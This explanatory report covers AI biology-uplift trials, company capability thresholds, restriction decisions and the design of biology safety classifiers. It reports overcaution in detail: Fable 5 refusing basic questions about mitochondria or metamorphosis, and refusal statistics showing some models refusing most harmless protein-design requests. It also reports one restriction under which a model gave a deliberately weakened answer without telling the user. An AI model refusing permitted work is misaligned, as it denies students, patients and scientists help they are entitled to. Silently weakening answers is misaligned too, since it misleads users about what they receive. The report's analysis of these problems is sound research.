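Part of the apparent contradiction between the two trials comes from their units. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of success rates (1.4), while Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of odds (4.16). As odds ratios, the laboratory results for the four tasks after the warm-up range from about 0.8 for assembling DNA to 1.8 for cell culture. The 4.16 from the computer-based trial is still more than twice the highest of these.

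Better models can't explain the rest, because both trials took place around mid-2025 and both gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Claude Opus 4.

The type of work explains much more. On a written test, a novice who understands nothing can copy the model's answer and score as well as the model does. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches it better than reading about it.

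Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. When participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. The group using models sent in its first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

The control groups also had different baselines. On the virology questions, novices with the internet scored about 5%, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of the control group managed the cell culture task without any AI. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but patience and online videos apparently helped a lot.

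People's impressions were unreliable in both trials. Over the eight weeks in the laboratory, the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them, while the people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping. On the computer-based tasks, when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. This is a good reason to measure what people achieve rather than ask them how useful they found the model.

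The two trials measure uplift on different tasks, so neither replaces the other. The computer-based trial is more relevant to someone who needs a design or a plan, and the laboratory trial is more relevant to someone who has to make an experiment work. A developer that used the 4.16 figure from the computer-based trial to predict laboratory success would greatly overestimate the risk from novices, and one that used the laboratory result to dismiss help with planning would underestimate it.

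### What can hide uplift or exaggerate it

Even a well-designed trial can give a misleading figure if people in the model group get no help from the model, or people in the control group get help from one. Suppose that the people affected are otherwise typical. Then

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − r − c)

Here r is the share of the model group who got no help, perhaps because the model refused, and c is the share of the control group who got AI help anyway. If 20% of people succeed at a task without a model and 40% succeed with one, the true uplift is 20 points. But if the model refuses to help half of the model group, and a quarter of the control group reads AI-written search summaries that are just as useful, the measured uplift would be only 5 points.

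Few people in the laboratory trial departed from their assigned condition. Two of the 77 people in the model group left within two days without using the models, and four of the 76 controls admitted occasionally using AI for study. Even if those four had received the full benefit, the measured uplift would be about 92% of the true one, so contamination can't account for the missing effect.

As with test scores, refusals distort the result only if the developer wants to know what the model could add without its safeguards.

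Users' skill has a larger effect. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, but their use of the models afterwards varied widely. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Novices may get more out of the same models with practice, so an uplift figure can go out of date even if the models don't change. On written tasks, the gap in performance between novices using models and models alone gives a rough idea of how much novices could improve.

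Differences between people can also hide a modest effect. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so completing the core sequence essentially meant passing two hard tasks. If success on those two had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have passed both. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so success seems to have been concentrated in a few capable people. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted who would succeed at cell culture. Prior biology experience did not, though few participants had much.

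A few participants in the computer-based trial discovered that some test questions were online, which could have raised the control group's scores and made the models look less useful. People who know they have a powerful tool may also try harder, which could make the models look more useful.

The trial also had limits unrelated to bias. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, so success would not have shown that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

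### Smaller trials, and trials with experts

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran an earlier laboratory trial, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (2025), with ten people. They saw signs that a model helped but no significant difference, which was almost inevitable with so few people. With five people in each group, four successes against one would be a very large effect, but a one-sided test would still find it non-significant (P is about 0.10). Such a small trial is useful for finding out whether the tasks and instructions work, which Hong and colleagues needed to know before they settled on their own numbers.

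The first well-known uplift studies, from 2024, asked people to write plans. RAND's participants used ordinary public models, whose refusals hindered them. Users of one model scored slightly below the internet-only group and users of another scored slightly above it, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave the experts a research version that refused less. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither of these differences was statistically significant.

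OpenAI's results raise the question of whether people who already know some biology gain more from a model, which the trials with novices can't show. There are good reasons to expect that they do, since an expert can ask a precise question, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out a good suggestion. But experts also need less help, so a model may add little on easy tasks.

Anthropic has since run several trials with experts. In 2025 it reported that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone when planning how to reconstruct a virus. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described further work with biologists at this level. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The first group scored about 1.7 times as high, a statistically significant difference. Graders didn't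 consider any of the plans fully workable.

This is better evidence of expert uplift than the 2024 studies provided. The trial had only 33 participants, but scoring their work on a scale gave it more statistical power than a pass-or-fail outcome would have. Two important limits are that Anthropic tested its own model and that the biologists produced documents rather than laboratory results. Comparing Hong and colleagues' trial with the computer-based one suggests that gains on written tasks may not carry over to laboratory work, although experts should be better than novices at applying them there.

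Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that uses 2026 models or one that measures uplift for experienced biologists, although a web search could easily miss one. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and suggests extending it to people with more training, such as PhD students.

Repeating the trial could change expert opinion a good deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is far above 2.62, the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task, so a result that large would mean that something important had changed since mid-2025.

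## Deciding when a model needs restrictions

A test score or an uplift figure leads to a restriction only if someone has decided what to do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which introduces the 2026 version of its safety policy, describes its capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments.

The "then" (stricter safeguards) is the easier half because the company controls it. The "if" concerns an ability that nobody can test directly, because that would mean having people make a weapon. Developers have to use substitute measures to judge how close a model has come to that ability.

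### The thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Until 2026, Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3 and included radiological and nuclear weapons.

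CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February 2026, a model would have met CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with its own experts. Since May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a team with money could use the model in place of world-class specialists whom it can't recruit.

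The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, that correspond roughly to CB-1 and CB-2. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Unlike CB-2, Critical also covers a model that can complete the whole job through connected equipment without a person, even if the threat is known.

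Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single main level for this kind of misuse, called CBRN uplift 1. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to moderate resources enough that one would expect additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold depends mainly on expected harm, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's depend mainly on what the user becomes able to do.

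None of these definitions contains a number. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is more concrete. It considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group tries to start an epidemic, and identifies three technical barriers that currently make success very unlikely. It then proposes levels of AI ability that would suggest a barrier was eroding. Testers therefore know what to look for, but the levels apply only to that scenario, and the report says that others, such as misuse by states, need separate analysis.

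### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for requiring ASL-3, and the company could not show that Opus 4 was.

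The results of one trial explain why. People had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's later summary puts the threshold for this trial at 2.8 times (rather than the fivefold mark that puzzled Ho and Berg), which corresponds to a score of 70%. But Anthropic reports the 63% as plus or minus 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 50% to 76%, and 70% lies inside that range. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points. Its range ended at 53%, well short of 70%, and Anthropic left it under the ordinary safeguards. (Uncertainty about the control group's 25% would widen both ranges.)

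Other evidence was mixed. After questioning the models for three days, Deloitte staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would stop many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant's plan contained a critical failure. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers nevertheless found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we're not sure if we can rule out the risk".

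OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind followed in August, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early warning level for CBRN uplift 1.

Anthropic had said that it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary safeguards if further study showed them to be enough. Nine months later it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors, because nobody knows how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. By then the provisional measure had become a standing rule that any model with general abilities similar to or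 greater than those of Opus 4 automatically gets the stricter safeguards. Anthropic keeps its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is sensible, because a trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision, but it also means that the company no longer routinely uses these trials to find out how dangerous its best models are.

### The decisions of 2026

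The language became firmer with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that model's system card, records the finding as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". The reasons were that the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time, and that it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe by this route as very low but not negligible, because it assessed the model with its safeguards on.

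Attention then moved to CB-2, which Anthropic reworded on 26 May 2026, shortly before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, notes that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

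That description is hard to accept. In an August risk report covering all its models, Anthropic concluded that they may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" such people, so under that wording the same conclusion would have been very close to an admission that the models had crossed it. If a company changes a threshold just as its models approach it, the threshold no longer works as a commitment made in advance, even if the new version is better drafted.

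The change affected the meaning of the policy more than it affected users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protective measures for both, as gentic.news points out. Fable 5, the public version of the same model, launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects companies to continue rewriting a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and acting as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He thinks their recent decisions have been good, but would still like them to honour thresholds they now consider mistaken, because people under pressure to release a model can always find a reason why a crossing doesn't count.

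OpenAI reported a similar pattern for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra crossed three of OpenAI's four warning levels for help to novices, but none of the four for predicting laboratory results. This suggests that Astra can help beginners with known work but is much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. In the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2 either, mainly because experts found weaknesses in its strategic judgement, its original ideas and its assessment of its own reliability.

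### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A test can show that a model lacks an ability if the model fails at something easier that the ability requires. Showing that a model has the ability is harder, because it takes a demonstration on something close to the real task. Most biology tests were designed to rule abilities out, so a model that passes one may still be unable to do the real task, just as many people who can read a map couldn't navigate a ship across an ocean.

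Once such a test saturates, passing it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that models with the ability pass a certain test 99% of the time, while models without it pass 40% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 20% to about 0.4%, which is a strong reason to relax. If it passes, the chance rises to 38%. Now suppose that models have improved so much that even harmless ones pass 95% of the time. The new model will almost certainly pass, and the chance will then rise only from 20% to about 21%.

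In Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks the company used. Anthropic still ran the Virology Capabilities Test, but only to follow the trend, because all its models had outscored the experts. The tests relevant to CB-2 were also becoming too easy. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, which use harmless agents, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 and people with doctorates scored 0.14. The model exceeded the lower warning level on all six computational tasks and the upper one on three. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 could not give substantial help with novel weapons. It also said that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, and called one of the CB-2 tests a weak signal.

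When no remaining test can rule an ability out, the decision depends on expert judgement and on where the burden of proof lies. In 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, so it acted as though the model had. In 2026 it concluded that its models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because there was no convincing demonstration that they had. gentic.news argues that weak measurement creates a bias towards "not crossed", because a developer needs strong evidence to announce a crossing. It proposes adding intermediate warning levels, which a model could reach on weaker evidence and which would trigger some of the safeguards.

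The criticism of the official finding is fair. It is less fair as a criticism of Anthropic's actions, because the company put protections in place anyway. But those protections depend on goodwill, and a developer under more commercial pressure could cite the same finding and do nothing.

### Placing the alarm below the threshold

Warning levels have a second use, which is to allow for the time that testing and building take. Suppose that a developer measures some ability on a scale where 3.0 is the point at which safeguards must be running. The best models improve by 0.1 a month, the developer tests every four months, and new safeguards take two months to build. The right place for the alarm is then

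alarm level = threshold − growth per month × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

which gives 3.0 − 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 2.4.

Setting the alarm at 2.4 allows for both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just under 2.4, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and the next test is four months later. By then the score is just under 2.8, which does trigger it. The safeguards are ready two months after that, as the score reaches 3.0. If the developer had allowed only for building time and set the alarm at 2.8, a model could have scored 2.79 at one test and 3.19 at the next, with the safeguards still two months away.

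The answer is sensitive to its assumptions, as four versions of the same calculation show.

| Situation | Growth per month | Months between tests | Months to build | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Safeguards built in advance | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Less frequent tests | 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Faster growth | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |

If a test can also read 0.2 too low, perhaps because the testers gave the model too little computing time, the alarm threshold should drop by another 0.2 in every row.

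Anthropic has met most of these problems in practice. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, but they require a lower alarm threshold if nothing else changes.

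Anthropic dealt more successfully with the time it takes to build safeguards. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model whether or not that model needed them. When the Opus 4 test results were unclear, the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between delaying the release and risking a release without them.

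The formula's one serious weakness is that it assumes steady growth, when a single release can bring several months of progress. According to thezvi, the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equaled several release cycles of progress. If one release added 0.7 on the scale above, a model at 2.39 would be followed by one at 3.09, and an alarm set at 2.4 would give no warning. A developer can guard against this by testing each model before release and making the margin at least as large as the biggest jump it has seen.

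### Restricting early or waiting for evidence

A margin settles when to act on a threshold, but people also disagree about how much evidence should be necessary before anyone restricts anything.

The argument for acting early starts from the size of the possible loss. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. A restriction is worth having if

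reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > yearly cost of the restriction

A restriction that costs researchers and patients $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by at least one in 16,000. No laboratory trial could detect an effect that small, so a developer that waited for statistical proof would never get it.

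Supporters of early action add that an attack of this kind may come without warning, leaving no chance to learn from small failures first. Conclusive trials are also too slow and expensive to keep up with new models. Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed assessments make an attack more likely by creating a false sense of security. Starting early also gives a company practice. Anthropic expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect and wanted time to correct it.

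The argument for waiting starts from the same formula, which counts only marginal risk. If nine attackers in ten could use another model, the restriction works on only one in ten, so the underlying danger has to be ten times greater to justify the same restriction. The formula will also support almost any restriction if someone puts a large enough loss into it, so its result is only as reliable as the probability estimate.

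Those probabilities are extremely uncertain. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's August estimates for novel weapons give a well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding. They put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives about one in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives one in 500. This 400-fold difference is enough to make the same restriction look either wasteful or worthwhile. Thezvi considers several of the figures much too low, partly because Anthropic accepts that some states probably have weapons programmes already.

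Advocates of waiting can also point to the trials that found no significant uplift, especially Active Site's. Restrictions, meanwhile, are certain to hinder legitimate work immediately. Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards would frustrate legitimate users. Two months later it removed about 85% of the interventions in biology conversations without, in its view, letting harmful requests through, so most of what the first version blocked was harmless. Blocking harmless requests does real harm, but it is hard to see because nobody hears about a late diagnosis or a treatment that a laboratory never tried.

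Reports of real misuse have weakened one argument for waiting to restrict models, which is that no serious group would try to misuse them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological ones. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If he is right, serious groups have already tried. But an attempt to use a model doesn't show that the model helped, and almost all the misuse in the report involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos.

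The two errors also differ in how easily they can be undone. A developer can loosen a restriction within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't reverse an epidemic or recall open weights. This is the best reason to restrict before the evidence is complete, but it holds only if developers loosen restrictions that prove unnecessary. Their record is mixed. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's restrictions quickly, but the study meant to determine whether the "precautionary" measures of May 2025 should continue never took place. It seems best to restrict early where a failure would be catastrophic and the model clearly offers more than the alternatives, and to ask for evidence of real uplift before extending the restriction to ordinary biology.

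### Who checks the decision

Developers make these judgements about their own products, usually shortly before a release that they want to make. One outside group has published a review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed that the model probably does not meet CB-2, but objected to the company's reliance on subjective evidence in reaching that conclusion.

They noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations that mattered most, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A smaller group is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If each expert had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, three experts would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and ten would all miss it 0.1% of the time. Experts with similar training tend to share blind spots, so adding people would help less than these figures suggest, and would help most if the new people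 came from different fields.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, a task on designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, which would have cost $300 to $750 at the salaries the reviewers quote for comparable scientists. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. Models often do better on hard problems with more tokens, and the scores on this task still had room to rise. The reviewers asked Anthropic either to raise the token limit or to show how the score changes with it. They added that the company appeared to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026.

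The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks, although it gave outside organisations a nearly final version to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. At a minimum, they want an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They say SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report describes how this could work. SecureBio has the expertise, but it also helped Anthropic develop its threat models and some of its tests, so it would be better if other organisations did such reviews too.

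A review of this kind can reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR examined a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the automation of research, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports, but did not use it for the August report.

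The August report contains the clearest evidence that a company can miss something important when it assesses its own models. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and its staff read 62 flagged transcripts that deliberate safety testing could not explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The error lay in assuming that the safeguards covered every route to the model, not in the tests of the model's ability.

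### What the law requires

Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on frontier models in the United States as "mostly voluntary". That is accurate for the safeguards themselves, but in some places the law now requires developers to assess the risk and explain what they are doing about it.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can sign the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Signatories must define their own risk levels in advance, with a safety margin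 for testing errors, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. The code requires much of what the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found missing, but companies can share the results with the regulator without publishing them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of their assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other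 than an AI model. The law therefore compares models with non-AI sources, so the baseline does not shift as new models appear. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Neither the EU nor California specifies a test, score or level of uplift at which a developer must restrict a model. Companies set that threshold themselves, although the law can penalise them for failing to assess biological risk or for misdescribing their own policies.

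## Filtering requests without blocking ordinary biology

A developer that restricts a model needs a way to recognise the requests the restriction covers. People can't read every message sent to a popular model, so developers use classifiers. Classifiers make mistakes, and because very few people who ask about biology mean any harm, those mistakes mostly affect students, patients and scientists.

### How a classifier and a fallback work

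Anthropic calls the written rules for its biology classifier a "constitution". They describe what the classifier should flag and what it should allow, with harmless uses set out in detail. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revised the classifier by rewriting the rules, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retraining it on new examples that followed the rules. Staff then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content. The examples matter as much as the rules because a trained classifier judges a new request by its resemblance to them, so it can misjudge kinds of questions that the examples left out.

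The classifier sits in front of the main model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reaches Fable 5. Anthropic also uses classifiers to check the model's answers for harmful material. Because every request must be checked, the check has to be fast and use little compute, and one way to achieve this is to split it into two stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter in Claude Opus 5. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges it more carefully. If the probe flagged 5% of requests and the second model cleared four-fifths of those, only 1% of requests would be interrupted.

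A fallback, in which a weaker model answers the flagged request, removes less uplift than a refusal does. Suppose people score 30 on a task with the internet alone, 60 with the weaker model and 70 with the stronger one. A refusal removes all 40 points of uplift, while a fallback removes only 10. A fallback is therefore only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5, so Opus 5 accepts biology questions that Fable 5 hands off.

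Users also need to know that the switch has happened. Fortune (2026) contrasts the visible notice on Fable 5's biology fallbacks with another restriction at launch, under which the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. A scientist who sees a notice can take the question elsewhere, but without one may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do. Even visible fallbacks caused trouble for independent testers, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log that they had to search to find out which model had answered.

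### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When journalists at The Verge tried some basic ones, the model declined to explain mitochondria, cell membranes, hay fever, asthma medicines or how mRNA vaccines work, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026). It did answer a question about DNA. Spider's Web lists cancer among the topics Fable 5 would discuss, but Silicon Canals reports that questions about basic cancer mechanisms went to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

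Some of the false alarms had no visible connection to biology. Silicon Canals describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, whose Claude Code sessions set off the classifier when the only input was the word "Hello". The report doesn't give a cause. Opus 5's cybersecurity filter checks everything the model reads, including files and stored memory. If this classifier does the same, it may have reacted to the researcher's files, which would be full of biology.

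Anthropic had expected complaints. Its spokeswoman, Paruul Maheshwary, told The Verge that the company had deliberately chosen overly conservative safeguards so that it could release the model without further delay. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers, lawyers and others outside biology got a better model sooner, but most of the burden of the safeguards fell on biologists.

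Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 after a US export-control order on 12 June, which was unrelated to the biology filter, and restored access around the start of July with the filter still in place. Users posted screenshots of the model declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The physician-scientist Derya Unutmaz had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

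### The August revision and the safety margin

On 7 August Anthropic announced the retrained classifier. In the company's own tests, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

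The revision also deliberately left some harmless requests blocked. Anthropic divides biology content into four bands: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier is supposed to flag the last two. It also flags part of the "very likely harmless" band, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.

A developer wants this margin because a classifier can't score every request accurately. Suppose it gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and dual-use requests deserve a score of 60 or more. If the classifier is often wrong by up to 10 points, a request that deserves 62 may get 55. A blocking threshold of 60 would miss that request. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch it, but would also block many harmless requests that deserve scores in the fifties.

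A developer can reduce false alarms from such a system in two ways. It can raise the cut-off, which lets through more harmless requests but also more harmful ones, or it can make the scores more accurate, which allows a narrower margin without reducing safety. Anthropic says the boundary moved because the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. If so, most of the gain came from accuracy. But a higher cut-off would also have reduced fallbacks, and we can't tell from the 85% figure how much each change contributed.

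### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,000 harmless requests and, on average, 9.5 harmful ones, so only about one flagged request in a thousand is harmful. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

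Now suppose the developer cuts false alarms by 85%. The table shows the results if the classifier still catches 95% of harmful requests and if it catches only 80%.

| | Original classifier | 85% fewer false alarms, detection unchanged | 85% fewer false alarms, detection falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful requests caught | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
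| Harmful requests missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmful share of flagged requests | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 190 |
| Fall in total flags | – | 84.9% | 84.9% |

The classifier in the last column misses four times as many harmful requests as the original. Yet total flags fall by the same 84.9% in both cases, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the count. Anthropic's 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether detection stayed the same or got much worse. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for either version of the classifier, so outsiders have to take its word that the new one still works. It could publish what share of the harmful requests in a private test set each version caught.

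An average over all traffic also does not show who gets the false alarms. If 1% of requests concern biology, a classifier that blocks every biology question and nothing else has a false alarm rate of about 1%. Biologists could not use the model, though programmers would hardly notice the classifier. If fallbacks were cut by 85%, about 15% of biology questions would still fall back. If each question carried the same risk, someone who asked ten would have a 20% chance of finishing without an interruption (0.85^10). In practice the remaining fallbacks are concentrated in the restricted fields, so a virologist may see no improvement even though a student may never encounter a fallback.

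A single flag is also poor grounds for punishing anybody. With the original classifier, a developer that closed an account after every flag would wrongly close about a thousand accounts for each one it rightly closed. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. A vaccine researcher who asks about viruses all day would set off the classifier every time. If flags were independent, a second one would raise the odds of harm from about 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 12. An automatic fallback suits such weak evidence because it inconveniences an innocent user relatively little.

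### Testing whether models refuse the right requests

Outside researchers can't see a developer's traffic, but they can send a model their own questions and count the refusals. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set describe the same task but involve different proteins: one from the human body, one from a serious pathogen, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models, whose overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

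A high refusal rate does not mean that a model is good at spotting danger. To measure that, Weidener and colleagues used an index called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A perfect separation of the two groups scores 1.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | J |
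|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more requests than any other model but barely distinguished between the groups. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5 but no more dual-use requests, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them.

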